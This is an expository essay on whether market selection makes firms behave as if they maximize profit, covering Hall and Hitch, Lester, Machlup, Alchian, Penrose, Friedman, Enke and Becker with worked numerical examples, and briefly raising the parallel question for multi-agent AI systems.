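# Does market selection make firms act as if they maximize profit? The argument, its critics and its use as a precedent for AI collectives

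## Why economists doubted that firms maximize profit

In economics, the theory of the firm is about how businesses set their prices, output and employment. Its standard version assumes that firms maximize profit, meaning that each firm chooses the available action that yields the highest profit or, when outcomes are uncertain, the highest expected profit. Economists have argued since the late 1930s over whether real firms do this. They have also argued over whether competition could leave an economy full of firms that look like profit maximizers even though nobody running them is trying to maximize profit.

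### The textbook rule

A firm's profit is its revenue minus its costs. Marginal cost is what one more unit of output adds to costs, and marginal revenue is what it adds to revenue. To maximize profit, a firm should increase output as long as marginal revenue exceeds marginal cost.

Suppose a workshop makes desks. It pays $60 a week in rent however many it makes, and each desk takes $30 of wood and labor. It charges every customer the same price and has to lower that price to sell more desks.

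| Desks per week | Price | Revenue | Marginal revenue | Profit at $30 a desk | Profit at $50 a desk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $10 | −$10 |
| 2 | $90 | $180 | $80 | $60 | $20 |
| 3 | $80 | $240 | $60 | $90 | $30 |
| 4 | $70 | $280 | $40 | $100 | $20 |
| 5 | $60 | $300 | $20 | $90 | −$10 |
| 6 | $50 | $300 | $0 | $60 | −$60 |

The workshop can sell a fourth desk for $70, but only by taking $10 off each of the other three, so the fourth desk adds only $40 to revenue. That is more than the $30 it costs to make. A fifth desk would add $20 and cost $30, so the workshop should stop at four. The rent does not affect the choice, because the workshop pays the same rent however many desks it makes.

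The rule appeals to economists because it lets them predict how a firm will respond to a change in wages or taxes. If a wage rise pushes the cost of a desk from $30 to $50, the fourth desk costs more than it brings in, so the workshop drops back to three and needs less labor. A tax of $20 a desk would have the same effect. An economist can work this out without interviewing the owner, and the same reasoning applies to a whole industry. Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, described the firm in price theory as "only a theoretical link", a construct that connects a cause, such as a change in wage rates or excise taxes, to its effect on prices. If firms do not maximize profit, it is unclear why the link should hold.

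### The Oxford interviews

In the 1930s a group of Oxford economists studying the business cycle began asking businessmen how they ran their firms. In 1939 two of the group, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, published what they had learned about pricing. According to the economist Kay in *No accounting for creatures of habit*, few of the industrialists had heard of marginal cost or marginal revenue, let alone knew how to measure them.

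The managers described a simpler method. They calculated the average cost of a unit, including overheads, at some normal level of output, then added a customary profit margin, often 10 percent. Hall and Hitch called this rule of thumb "full cost" pricing. If the desk workshop followed it, with four desks a week as its normal output, it would put the full cost of a desk at $45 (its $30 of wood and labor plus a quarter of the rent) and charge $49.50. At that price it would sell six desks and earn $57, although it could earn $100 at the best price of $70. Reaching $70 would take a margin of about 56 percent, and nothing in the rule leads the owner to that figure. This is why Hall and Hitch concluded, as Mongin (1997) reports in *The Marginalist Controversy*, that full-cost pricing could produce maximum profit only by accident.

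Hall and Hitch admitted in their article (translated into Japanese by 宮坂 in *フル・コスト・プリンシプル研究（2）*) that their evidence was thin. They interviewed 33 manufacturers, three retailers and two builders, whom they met through personal introductions and suspected were abler than the average manager. If abler managers behave more as the textbook says, the sample would understate how common full-cost pricing was. Of the 38 firms, 12 always priced at full cost, 15 did so in normal times, and three accepted the principle but could not keep to it in a long depression. The other eight did not follow the rule, including one that behaved more or less as the textbook says and four that deliberately cut prices in ordinary times because they judged that the extra sales would make up for it.

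Of the 30 adherents, 12 said they would charge less than full cost if trade became bad enough, while only two would charge more in a boom. Heflebower (1955), in *Full Costs, Cost Changes, and Prices*, thought that so much debate had rarely followed from so little evidence. He also pointed out that detailed studies of single industries had mostly failed to confirm what the interviews and questionnaires suggested.

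But later and much larger surveys support Hall and Hitch's findings on how firms say they set prices. Altomonte (2015) presents answers from more than 14,000 European firms. Of those that set their own prices, roughly 75 percent mark up total cost and only 25 percent mark up variable or marginal cost. It is harder to establish what this practice means.

Hall and Hitch's managers had several reasons for basing prices on cost. They did not know what customers would pay or how rivals would react. They feared that competitors would match a price cut but not a price rise, so either move would lose money. Changing prices was also expensive and annoyed dealers, and many managers felt that a price based on cost was the right one to charge. Hall and Hitch turned the fear about rivals into a theory of why prices stay put, in which demand falls sharply above the going price and grows very little below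 it. But as Mongin observes, a firm that keeps its price because any change would reduce its profit is maximizing profit, and it needs some idea of demand to do so. The theory is therefore hard to reconcile with Hall and Hitch's claim that producers cannot know their demand.

There was a way to test whether the customary margin was maximization under another name. The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson, whose 1933 book set out the theory that Hall and Hitch were challenging, had a formula for the margin a maximizer would choose:

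(P − MC) / P = 1 / e

Here P is the price, MC is marginal cost, and e is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. For the desk workshop at its best price, the left side is 40/70 and e is 1.75, so the two sides are equal. The formula implies that margins are wider where customers are slower to leave. Heflebower, whose 1953 conference report did much to end the debate in America, found that margins rose and fell roughly with the business cycle and took this as support for the standard theory. Mongin objects that Heflebower never tried even a rough test of the formula. If margins move with demand, managers are paying attention to demand, but they may not be choosing the most profitable margins.

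### Lester's questionnaire and Machlup's reply

The American labor economist Richard Lester challenged the theory with evidence about employment. Around 1940 a minimum wage raised labor costs in the South of the United States relative to the North, but employment in some of the affected industries then grew faster in the South. In 1946 Lester published the results of a questionnaire that asked companies how they responded when their relative costs rose. The most common answer was that they made production more efficient, followed by adding labor-saving equipment, increasing sales effort, and changing the price or quality of the product. Cutting output and employment, the textbook response, came last.

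Lester concluded that the whole marginal approach was in doubt. The answer about efficiency counts most against the theory, because a firm that can find savings after a wage rise could presumably have found them before it, in which case it had been passing up profit. New equipment is weaker evidence, since a machine may become worth buying to a profit-maximizing firm only when labor gets more expensive. The last-place ranking of employment cuts does not show that employment held steady, because the list ranks responses by frequency, not by the number of jobs affected. A company that raises its prices will probably sell less and come to need fewer workers, even if its managers would never describe that as a decision to cut employment.

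Fritz Machlup replied the same year in the same journal, the *American Economic Review*, and also challenged Hall and Hitch. He distrusted questionnaires altogether because he thought they produced unrepresentative samples and ambiguous answers. Even taken at face value, he argued, the answers counted only against the simplest textbook model, in which a firm under perfect competition maximizes its short-run profit. Other marginalist models could accommodate them. A cartel, for instance, might use full-cost pricing to keep its members in line. This is a fair defense of the theory against the surveys, but it also means that surveys can't support the theory, because it can accommodate any result.

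Machlup's best-known argument was an analogy with driving. A theory of overtaking would have the driver estimate the speeds of three vehicles and the distances between them, and calculate whether there is room to pass. A real driver sizes up the situation and goes. Similarly, a manager who has never heard of marginal revenue may still behave roughly as economic theory predicts. Twenty years later, Machlup thought that readers had missed half the point of the analogy. The theory of overtaking predicts that fog will slow the traffic, but not that any particular driver will slow down, and it works only if there are many cars on the road. In the same way, economists can use price theory to predict how a wage rise will affect the price of cotton textiles, but not what one textile company will charge. Machlup conceded that economists need a richer model for an industry with only a few large firms.

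Mongin finds Machlup's argument less useful against Lester than it looks. Machlup wanted economists to judge the theory by its predictions about whether prices, output and employment rise or fall, but Lester was disputing those same predictions.

By about 1955 most economists in America and Britain considered the dispute settled in favor of the standard theory. Machlup was more cautious. He wrote in 1967 that the dispute of 1946 had "ended in a draw", because the standard theory still dominated the textbooks while research on its rivals filled the journals. Nubbemeyer (2010), in *A Reconsideration of Full-Cost Pricing*, argues that the debate stopped too early, since defenders of the standard theory never produced convincing evidence for it and firms went on pricing at full cost.

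### Motives, behavior and markets

Part of the trouble was that "firms maximize profit" can mean different things. It can be a claim about motives, that managers try to earn as much as possible. It can be a claim about behavior, that firms' prices and output are the most profitable available, whatever their managers have in mind. Or it can be a claim about markets, that prices, output and employment across an industry move as they would if every firm maximized profit. Machlup drew much the same distinction in 1967, and said that price theory needed only the claim about markets. Economists make an "as-if" claim when they predict what firms will do by supposing that the firms maximize profit, whether or not anyone in them tries to. The claims about behavior and about markets are both as-if claims.

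None of these claims guarantees another. An owner may try hard to maximize profit and misjudge demand. The desk workshop may charge the profit-maximizing price of $70 only because the owner's father always did. And an industry can respond to some changes as the theory predicts even if none of its firms has found the best price. Suppose every workshop prices at full cost plus 10 percent, and the wage rise takes the cost of a desk from $30 to $50. Each workshop raises its price from $49.50 to $71.50 and sells three desks instead of six. A maximizer would have gone from four desks to three. An economist who assumed that the workshops maximize profit would therefore be wrong about how many desks they sell, but right that employment would fall.

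If the rent rises from $60 to $80 instead, a maximizer changes nothing, because the rent doesn't affect the best output. The full-cost workshop spreads the higher rent over its normal output, raises its price to $55 and sells five desks instead of six. The claim about markets can therefore hold for a change in wages but fail for a change in rent, so it makes little sense to accept or reject it without specifying the change.

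The Oxford interviews undermined the claim about motives. Anyone who still wanted to defend the claim about behavior or the claim about markets needed another reason to believe it, and economists came to rely on market selection, the process by which profitable firms survive and grow while loss-making firms shrink or close. If many workshops each use an inherited margin, a few may happen to charge about $70, the most profitable price. If those few expand while the others close, most desks will eventually come from workshops that charge that price, even if no owner ever calculated it. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois 2008) recounts that Armen Alchian, who argued in 1950 that the market keeps the firms that make money whatever their intentions, thought of the biological comparison while teaching Lester's and Machlup's articles to a class, and later called both of their positions irrelevant.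 Milton Friedman's 1953 essay, which used selection to defend treating firms as maximizers, also grew out of the controversy. According to *Friedman's 1953 essay and the marginalist controversy* (Backhouse 2009), it played a major part in resolving it.

The same question now arises for AI systems made of many agents. Developers can train or select such a system on its joint results even when no agent in it pursues the overall goal. It is unclear whether the system as a whole will then act as if it pursued that goal.

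## Alchian: the market selects survivors, whatever their motives

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian tried to keep economists' predictions about firms without assuming that managers maximize profit. He argued that managers cannot do so, because under uncertainty the instruction to maximize profit does not tell them what to do. But he argued that an economist who knows what firms need to stay in business can still predict which kinds of firm will survive.

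### Why a manager cannot simply maximize

Suppose the owner of the desk workshop has to choose between two contracts. One will earn $300 in a good season and lose $80 in a bad one. The other will earn $120 in a good season and $80 in a bad one. After the season, it is clear which contract would have paid more. Beforehand, the two ranges of outcomes overlap, so the owner cannot choose by the rule "take the contract with the maximum profit". Alchian credited this point to the economist Gerhard Tintner. Each action has a spread of possible outcomes, and a spread cannot be the maximum the way a single number can. The owner may prefer one spread to the other, but needs another criterion to say why.

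The usual criterion is expected profit, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If good and bad seasons are equally likely, the risky contract has an expected profit of $110, compared with $100 for the other. Alchian thought that this criterion begged the question because it ignores the spread of outcomes, which matters to an owner whom an $80 loss would bankrupt. He went too far in calling profit maximization meaningless under uncertainty, since expected profit is a definite rule for anyone who knows the probabilities, though his complaint applies better to managers who don't know them.

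Alchian knew how poor business forecasts could be. Levallois describes a study that he made at RAND of 22 types of aircraft from the Second World War. Contractors predicted their costs with a "learning curve":

log₁₀ m = a + b log₁₀ N

Here m is the labor needed per pound of the Nth plane, and a and b are constants. In the version Alchian remembered, labor per pound fell by 20 percent each time output doubled, which makes b about −0.32. He found that for a run of 1,000 planes the curves' predictions were off by 25 percent on average. No alternative seemed to fit better, so he did not reject the curves. But he concluded that a planner cannot reliably choose between two programs whose predicted labor needs differ by less than the likely error. He finished the study in 1949, at about the time he was writing the paper on selection, which describes actions whose possible outcomes overlap, much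 as these forecasts did.

### A test that many firms can pass

Alchian wrote that "realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," whatever reasoning or luck produced them. This standard is much easier to meet than the textbook rule of maximizing profit. For example, six workshops could have the same costs and customers as the one in the table above but inherit different prices, from $100 down to $50. At a cost of $30 a desk, all six make money and survive, though the best earns ten times as much as the worst.

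Competition makes the test harder, because a rival with lower costs can undercut a workshop and turn its comfortable profit into a loss. Alchian compared the market to a race in which the fastest runner wins the prize even if all the runners loaf. A firm has to do well relative to its actual rivals, and a better method that none of them uses doesn't threaten it.

Alchian temporarily assumed that nobody has any foresight, to see what this test could achieve by itself. In his example, thousands of travelers set out from Chicago, each choosing a road at random, and only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will soon be. If someone moves the gasoline to a different road, some travelers stranded there can move again, and traffic will appear on that road instead, although no traveler has changed course. An observer might call the travelers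 on the right road wise or farsighted, although they were only lucky.

The example is simpler than most markets because only one road is usable, so the travelers who survive are exactly those who chose the best road. If two roads had gas stations and one was a hundred miles longer, travelers would keep using both. The prediction also requires that someone took the right road at the start, which is why Alchian specified a varied set of travelers.

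Alchian thought that when even the best evidence leaves well-informed people disagreeing, their decisions taken together may be as scattered as if they had tossed coins, though he did not think that managers actually choose at random.

### A wage rise that changes no firm

Alchian applied the same reasoning to the answers to Lester's questionnaire. If real wages rise and every businessman truthfully says that he has not adjusted his workforce, the industry may still end up using less labor per unit of capital.

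Suppose ten workshops each use ten workers and ten machines, and ten others each make the same number of desks with six workers and fifteen machines. A worker costs $125 a week and a machine $100, so every workshop spends $2,250 a week, and each takes in $2,450. If the wage rises to $150 and the price of desks stays the same, the labor-heavy workshops lose $50 a week while the others still make $50. Once the labor-heavy workshops close, the industry has 0.4 workers per machine, down from 0.64. The textbook predicts this shift toward machines, but here it happens without any firm changing how it makes desks.

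Alchian concluded that questionnaires about how managers respond cannot test the marginal theory of labor demand. Machlup had also wanted to protect the theory from survey evidence, but economists can still check Alchian's version. If selection explains the change in employment, they should see its effects in which firms close and which grow.

Even the direction of the change is less certain than the example suggests. If the cost of a desk rises from $30 to $50 for the six workshops with different prices, the ones selling one, five and six desks start to lose money. When they close, average output falls from 3.5 desks to 3, much as a maximizer would cut back from four desks to three. But if the only workshops had been the ones selling two and three desks, both would still make money at the higher cost, so neither would close and output would not fall.

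Alchian acknowledged the difficulty toward the end of the paper, where he wrote that confidence in the predicted effects of a tax or a minimum wage depends on how close firms were to the optimum beforehand. But in the next paragraph he said without qualification that economists can predict those effects. That claim holds only if the surviving firms are either already near the optimum or varied enough for the change to push some of them into loss.

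### How long luck can last

Alchian argued that luck could explain even firms that have prospered for a century, and he illustrated this with a game from the French mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Every toss is an even bet, and a pair stops playing as soon as both players have won the same number of tosses.

A pair is still playing after N tosses only if the players have not been level at any point since the first toss. When N is even, the chance of this equals the chance that they are level at toss N itself. With four tosses there are 16 possible sequences, of which six leave the players level at the end and six others never bring them level at all. In general, the chance is the number of ways to split N tosses evenly, divided by 2 to the power N. For large N this is very close to

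√(2 / (πN))

The players make 28,800 tosses a day, or about 105 million in ten years if they never take a day off. The formula then gives each pair a chance of about 0.000078 of still playing, so about 78 of a million pairs should remain.

| Time played | Tosses | Pairs still playing, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 103,000 |
| 1 day | 28,800 | 4,700 |
| 1 year | 10.5 million | 246 |
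| 10 years | 105 million | 78 |
| 100 years | 1.05 billion | 25 |
| 1,000 years | 10.5 billion | 8 |

Alchian's own figures were a hundred-odd pairs still playing after ten years and, if heirs took over the game, a dozen or so after a thousand. These are of the same order of magnitude, and the match is slightly closer if the Parisians don't play on weekends and holidays.

The leaders of the surviving pairs would look skilled, even though each still has only an even chance of winning the next toss. The average lead over all million pairs, counting zero for those that have stopped, stays at one toss throughout. After ten years only 78 pairs still have a lead, so their leaders must be almost 13,000 tosses ahead on average. They would also look secure, because a pair that has lasted ten years has a 71 percent chance of lasting ten more, whereas a new pair has only about a 10 percent chance of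 getting through its first minute.

Borel's game shows only that nobody can rule out luck as the reason old firms survive unless they know how many firms started. If only a thousand pairs had begun the game, an average of 0.08 pairs would be left after ten years, so finding even one would be a reason to suspect that something besides luck was involved. The size and frequency of the bets matter too. If one toss stands for a year's trading, 8 percent of pairs will last a century. Alchian suggested that the real world might even have fewer old firms than chance alone would produce.

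Eliminating the losers improves later results only if whatever made the winners succeed keeps working. The travelers who happened to take the right road are still on it the next day and will find more gas there, but the gamblers who are far ahead have no advantage on the next toss.

### Copying and experimenting

Alchian first showed what selection could do if firms behaved randomly, then considered firms that act with a purpose. He thought managers do pursue profit but rarely know enough to work out the best action, so they copy firms that seem to be doing well. Conventional markups and standard accounting ratios, which look like blind custom, may reflect what successful firms used to do. This gives the managers in the Oxford interviews a reason for their customary margins, but a weak one, because they may be copying something that accompanied success without causing it.

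Alchian added that nobody can follow a rule of full-cost pricing. The desk workshop can charge $49.50, but whether it recovers its full cost depends on how many customers buy. He compared trying to follow the rule to controlling a car's speed by moving the speedometer needle by hand.

Copying also spares managers from decisions that others might later find inexcusable. A firm that copies a rival badly may even stumble on an improvement that other firms then copy. Alchian thought that some people also innovate deliberately, but whether others call them innovators or reckless depends on whether they succeed.

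A firm can find its profit-maximizing position by trial and error if profit rises steadily to a single peak and customers stay the same while the firm experiments. For example, if the desk workshop starts at $50 and keeps raising its price by $10, its weekly profit goes from $60 to $90 to $100 and then back to $90, so the owner knows to return to $70. Economists had often assumed that firms could find the maximum this way, but Alchian considered the evidence "overwhelmingly unfavorable" to the idea that economic life meets these conditions.

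To show what happens when there is more than one peak, Alchian described a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of the rock it is on, but it might have to go down for a while before it can reach the top of the mound. Similarly, a workshop might have to lose money for some years before a new way of making desks became profitable.

Changing conditions make trial and error even harder. If profit goes up after a price rise, but a new office block opened nearby in the same month, the owner cannot tell how much the price rise contributed. Firms then learn only whether a result is tolerable, and trial and error decides which of them survive. Alchian concluded that the economy finds successful methods because many firms try different things at once, and that no single firm has to be able to find the best method by itself.

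### What survivors need not be

Alchian wrote that how common a practice becomes depends on how likely firms are to try it and how likely it is to survive if they do. Suppose one way of running a workshop keeps 90 percent of its users in business, but only one firm in a thousand thinks of it. Another keeps 30 percent in business, and half of all firms use it. Out of a thousand firms, about 150 survivors will use the worse method and at most one will use the better. The better method might catch up if the market repeated the same test many times, but its only user would have to stay in business that long. An economist who predicts that the best practice will prevail has to assume that firms are likely to try whatever is likely to survive, and Alchian asked what reason there was to assume this.

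Selection can only work on what firms have tried, so Alchian did not claim that the survivors are optimal. He wrote that selection may push them toward an optimum that nobody can identify in advance, but he warned that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms will converge on it.

Many readers have credited Alchian with a stronger claim. Econlib's encyclopedia entry *Armen A. Alchian* describes his argument as being that the surviving firms are those whose managers came close to maximizing profit, by luck or by design. Neil Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, blames this reading on economists who mistook Friedman's stronger version of the argument for Alchian's own. Kay says Alchian carefully rejected the thesis that now bears his name. Rosolino Candela, writing for Econlib, agrees and traces the label "the Alchian thesis" to a 1980 book by Mark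 Blaug. Levallois disagrees with Kay and thinks Alchian did expect industries to end up full of maximizing firms.

The 1950 text supports Kay. Alchian expected movement toward the optimum, at least in favorable conditions, but he said several times that nothing guarantees reaching it. His later account was less careful, and closer to Friedman than to his own paper. In a 1996 reminiscence about the class in which he first made the argument, included in *Choice and Cost under Uncertainty* (Alchian 2006), he remembered the point as being that competition evolves toward the fittest, "whom economists characterize as profit maximizers".

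### Penrose's objection

In 1952 Edith Penrose, a former doctoral student of Machlup, attacked Alchian's and the economist Kenneth Boulding's use of biology. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she argued that an analogy can explain something only if the two processes have enough in common. Firms, unlike plants, are run by people who are trying to make a profit, and she thought a theory of the firm that ignores this omits one of the main causes. Liberty Matters (2017) quotes her objection that such analogies suggest explanations that do not depend on "the conscious willed decisions of human beings". In a passage reproduced in *Economics and Biology* (2020), she wrote that the "chief danger" of a sweeping analogy is that it frames a problem so narrowly that it hides important matters.

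Penrose also had a political worry, that describing the growth of firms as natural selection makes it seem inevitable and draws attention away from public policy. Levallois thinks later readers have consistently ignored this worry. Penrose cited Rockefeller's remark that the growth of a large business is merely a survival of the fittest. Levallois connects her worry with her opposition to McCarthyism. Senator McCarthy accused her Johns Hopkins colleague Owen Lattimore of spying for the Soviet Union, and in 1953 she became secretary of the fund for his defense. Levallois admits having no direct evidence that politics shaped her criticism. The worry is about how people might use Alchian's argument, which could be sound even if they misused it.

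Another of her objections concerned the predictions themselves. As Garcia Gojon (2023) summarizes it in *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing*, if economists can know which firms will survive, they must know how to make a profit, and then businesspeople could know this too. Alchian replied in 1953 that knowing the conditions for survival is different from knowing how to meet them in a particular case. He was right about the wage example, because an economist can tell that higher wages favor firms that use less labor without knowing which machines a workshop should buy.

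Alchian replied that his theory did not depend on the biological analogy. He said that an earlier draft had not mentioned it and that he had added it because readers thought it would help. Penrose's rejoinder quoted his own statement that the approach "embodies the principles of biological evolution and natural selection". She was right about his wording, but the argument works without the analogy, because the travelers in his example would still run out of gas if he had never compared them to plants.

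More damagingly, she pointed out in her rejoinder that selection among random actions gives the same results as maximization only if competition is intense, which Alchian had simply assumed. If firms act at random, it is hard to see where intense competition would come from. In Alchian's own example of a race, the winner may be slow if every runner loafs. Similarly, all six prices in the desk example can last indefinitely if no workshop is trying to take customers from the others. Alchian could answer that his full account includes people who copy, experiment and chase profits, and that these people supply the competition. But then motives help determine how good a firm has to be to survive, even though they may not affect whether a firm with given costs and prices meets that standard.

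Garcia Gojon illustrates the point with a small model. Two firms each choose at random among nine combinations of inputs and products. A new firm, also choosing at random, replaces any firm that makes a loss, while a firm that makes money or breaks even repeats its choice for good. In the long run, both firms earn the maximum profit in only 16 percent of outcomes. In the rest, both make a smaller profit or just break even. The model's assumptions favor this result, since no third firm can enter and no firm copies another or grows. But it shows that the positive-profit criterion alone can stop the search at the first choice that avoids a loss.

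Penrose later became friendlier to evolutionary economics, and told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she had revised her opinion.

### Statistics before biology

Historical research partly supports Alchian's claim that biology was not essential to his theory. Levallois found that Alchian came to the argument mainly through statistics. In 1938 he took a course that introduced him to the methods of Ronald Fisher, the leading statistician of the day and a founder of modern evolutionary theory. Fisher treated natural selection as a change in the makeup of a population, and did not need to follow the fate of each organism. Alchian also gained practical experience of selection during the war, when he devised statistical tests for assigning cadets to aircrews.

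In November 1949 Alchian wrote to Friedman, who was refereeing the paper, that he was trying to bring the methods of statistical mechanics and evolutionary biology into economics. Statistical mechanics explains the temperature and pressure of a gas by the random motion of its molecules. A footnote in the published paper makes the same connection, saying that firms need not know the economist's diagrams, just as atoms do not know the laws of nature. Levallois concludes that the argument was chiefly statistical and only secondarily evolutionary. Alchian's later recollections do not settle the matter. In 1953 he said that an early draft contained no biology, but in 1996 he remembered telling his students that Lester and Machlup should have said, "Read Darwin!" The letter, which he wrote while the paper was under review, names both sources.

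The two sources support different parts of the argument. The pressure of a gas is predictable because many erratic movements average out. Similarly, an industry may behave predictably even if each firm does not. But averaging gives no reason to expect firms to become more profitable. Alchian needed the market to eliminate some firms for that, and how much this raises profitability depends on the strength of competition, which Penrose had accused him of taking for granted.

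## Friedman and Enke: survivors can be treated as maximizers

A firm need only avoid losses to pass Alchian's test, so many firms can pass it while earning far less than they could. Stephen Enke, an economist whom Alchian thanked in the 1950 paper, argued in *On maximizing profits* (1951) that the test becomes much stricter if competition is intense, because only firms at or near the optimum then earn enough to survive in the long run. An economist can then predict what an industry will do by assuming that every firm in it maximizes profit, even if the survivors reached their positions by luck.

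### When only the best price avoids a loss

Suppose six desk workshops charge different prices and compete for a limited number of sites, so their bidding raises the rent. Each desk still costs $30 to make. The last three columns show weekly profit at different rents.

| Price | Desks per week | Rent of $60 | Rent of $125 | Rent of $160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | $10 | −$55 | −$90 |
| $90 | 2 | $60 | −$5 | −$40 |
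| $80 | 3 | $90 | $25 | −$10 |
| $70 | 4 | $100 | $35 | $0 |
| $60 | 5 | $90 | $25 | −$10 |
| $50 | 6 | $60 | −$5 | −$40 |

At a rent of $60, all six workshops survive. At $125, three survive. They sell an average of four desks each, as a maximizer would, although two of them don't charge the profit-maximizing price. At $160, only the workshop that charges that price, $70, breaks even. A firm still needs only to avoid a loss to survive, but at this rent it can do so only by charging $70.

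The rent reaches $160 only if some workshop can pay that much. If nobody had tried a price of $70, the best workshops would be the ones charging $80 and $60, and neither could pay more than $150. Bidding would stop at $150, and both would survive. Intense competition makes the survivors about as good as the best firm in the market, so Enke's conclusion holds only if that firm is close to the optimum.

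### Leaves, billiards and businesses

Friedman (1953) came to a similar view of firms in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* by asking more generally how scientists should judge a theory. He began with falling objects. The formula for how far an object falls in a given time holds exactly only in a vacuum. It works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, even though air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, but it is wildly wrong for a feather at the same pressure. The only way to tell whether 15 is close enough to zero for a given object is to drop it and compare the prediction with the result.

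He then made up the hypothesis that a tree's leaves are positioned as if each one deliberately sought as much sunlight as it could get, given the position of its neighbors. This correctly implies that leaves are usually denser on the south side of a tree, but less so on the northern slope of a hill. Leaves know no optics and cannot move around the tree, but the hypothesis is only about how densely they grow. According to Friedman, it works because sunlight helps leaves grow, so more of them survive where there is more sun.

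Similarly, an observer could predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player measures every angle and solves the equations of motion. The player does neither, but someone who could not get roughly the same results would not be an expert.

Friedman thought it "only a short step" from these examples to firms. He wrote that, under a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they knew their costs and demand and set marginal cost equal to marginal revenue. He thought a businessman's statement that he prices at average cost is about as informative as that of a billiard player who says he "just figures it out" and then rubs a rabbit's foot.

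Friedman expected this of firms because of selection. A firm's behavior may come from "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot", but if it happens to match what a maximizer would do, the firm will prosper and gain resources to expand. If it does not, the firm will tend to lose resources and can survive only if outsiders add more.

Alchian relied mainly on loss-making firms closing. Friedman added growth, which can favor the best firms even when the others survive. But he described only two kinds of firm, those that act like maximizers and expand, and those that don't and lose resources. At a rent of $60, a workshop that charges $80 fits neither description. It earns $90 a week and can expand, but more slowly than one that earns $100. If the two groups start at the same size and the better workshops grow by 10 percent a year while the others grow by 9 percent, the better ones will make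 up about 61 percent of the total after fifty years. According to Garcia Gojon, Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that this kind of filtering is too slow to remove all the non-maximizers.

### Method and selection

Friedman made two arguments, and one could be right even if the other is wrong. The first, about method, is that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, whether or not its assumptions describe real managers. This principle doesn't depend on selection. Even if governments covered every loss and no firm ever closed, economists who followed it would still favor the theory of profit maximization as long as its predictions came true. The second argument, about markets, is that selection gives economists a reason to expect good predictions before anyone has checked them.

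Friedman put more weight on the theory's record, the countless applications that had failed to contradict it. He conceded that this record was "extremely hard to document" because it was scattered through memorandums and monographs on other subjects. Such a record is weak evidence if nobody has counted the failures. In a footnote, Friedman acknowledged that Lester had offered evidence against the predictions themselves, including evidence on employment after changes in the minimum wage. Of the other papers he listed from the dispute, he found only one, by George Stigler, that mentioned this evidence.

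Friedman was scathing about the surveys. He wrote that asking businessmen what affects their decisions tests economic theory about as well as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long tests theories of longevity. The comparison works against a manager who explains why the firm has prospered. It works less well against the Oxford interviews, because Hall and Hitch mainly asked how firms set prices, and managers probably know that even if they are wrong about why their firms have survived.

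Friedman also saw that a theory can work in one setting and fail in another. The formula for falling objects assumes a vacuum, yet it is inaccurate for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, where the air is closer to a vacuum than at sea level. He thought a theory must specify the circumstances in which it works. For firms, though, he specified only "a wide range of circumstances", so an economist can't use his account to judge whether a prediction that has held in familiar conditions will hold in new ones.

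Friedman preferred to explain the arrangement of the tree's leaves by growth rather than by the leaves seeking sunlight, because the growth explanation belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests. The economist Tjalling Koopmans later argued that economists should likewise build their theory of firms on selection itself.

### Shoppers who choose at random

In 1962 Gary Becker showed that economists don't need to assume people maximize anything to predict that they will buy less of a good when its price rises.

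Suppose that every household has $60 a week to spend on bread and cheese and splits it at random, with every split equally likely. When a loaf costs $2, a household can buy up to 30 loaves, and the average household buys 15. When the price rises to $3, the most it can buy is 20 and the average falls to 10. In general,

average number of loaves = aI / p

where I is income, p is the price of a loaf and a is the average share of income that households spend on bread, here one half. Peck (2006) points out that the shares can vary in any way around this average. The resulting demand is the same as that of a consumer who maximizes a standard utility function, one that leads the consumer to spend a fixed share of income on each good.

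The prediction is poor for any one household. If each household draws a new split after the price rise, a third of them will buy more bread than before. But the average across 10,000 households will almost certainly be between 9.75 and 10.25 loaves.

Becker's result depends on the average share of the budget spent on bread staying roughly the same. If households tried to buy as much bread as before, and the average share rose from one half to three quarters, they would still buy an average of 15 loaves at the higher price. But the budget limits even these households. One that used to buy 24 loaves for $48 would now need $72, which is more than its budget, so it would have to buy fewer.

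Becker made a similar argument about producers, though Shalizi finds it less tidy in *Of Microfoundations* (2018). Higher prices make more techniques and scales of production profitable. Since firms cannot run losses forever, more of them can stay in business when prices are high, so supply rises with price whatever managers are thinking. Like Alchian's argument about wages, this works only if the price change pushes some firms into or out of loss.

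Becker meant to defend standard economics by arguing that its predictions about markets would survive even if its critics were right about how people decide. But his result also removes some of the evidence for rational choice. In a passage quoted in Murray (2024), *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*, Becker wrote that households behave "not only 'as if' they were rational but also 'as if' they were irrational", since the main evidence for one fits the other equally well. Shalizi concludes that economists should stop relying on the assumption of rationality until they have independent support for it, and that they can no longer infer people's welfare from market prices and quantities. He is right that a falling demand curve cannot show that anyone is maximizing. To test for maximization, economists have to look at choices on which random and rational consumers would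 differ. Moscati and Tubaro's *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that use Becker's random consumer as the alternative to the rational one.

The economist Israel Kirzner replied to Becker that the shoppers in this model take prices as given (Langlois 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*). Somebody has to set the price of bread and change it when bakers run out or have loaves left over. According to Econlib, Kirzner concluded that at least some people in the market must act with a purpose.

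### Traders with one line of code

Thirty years later, Dhananjay (Dan) Gode and Shyam Sunder ran an experiment in which random traders set the prices too. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, traces it to a course on program trading he designed at Carnegie Mellon University after the 1987 stock market crash. His students first traded with each other by keyboard and then wrote programs to trade for them. They wanted to compete against a program by their teachers, so Gode and Sunder wrote one whose strategy took a single line of code. In a market filled with 12 copies of it, the traders together made about 99 percent of the possible gains, as much as the students had made in person. Gode and Sunder assumed their software had a bug and spent months looking for it.

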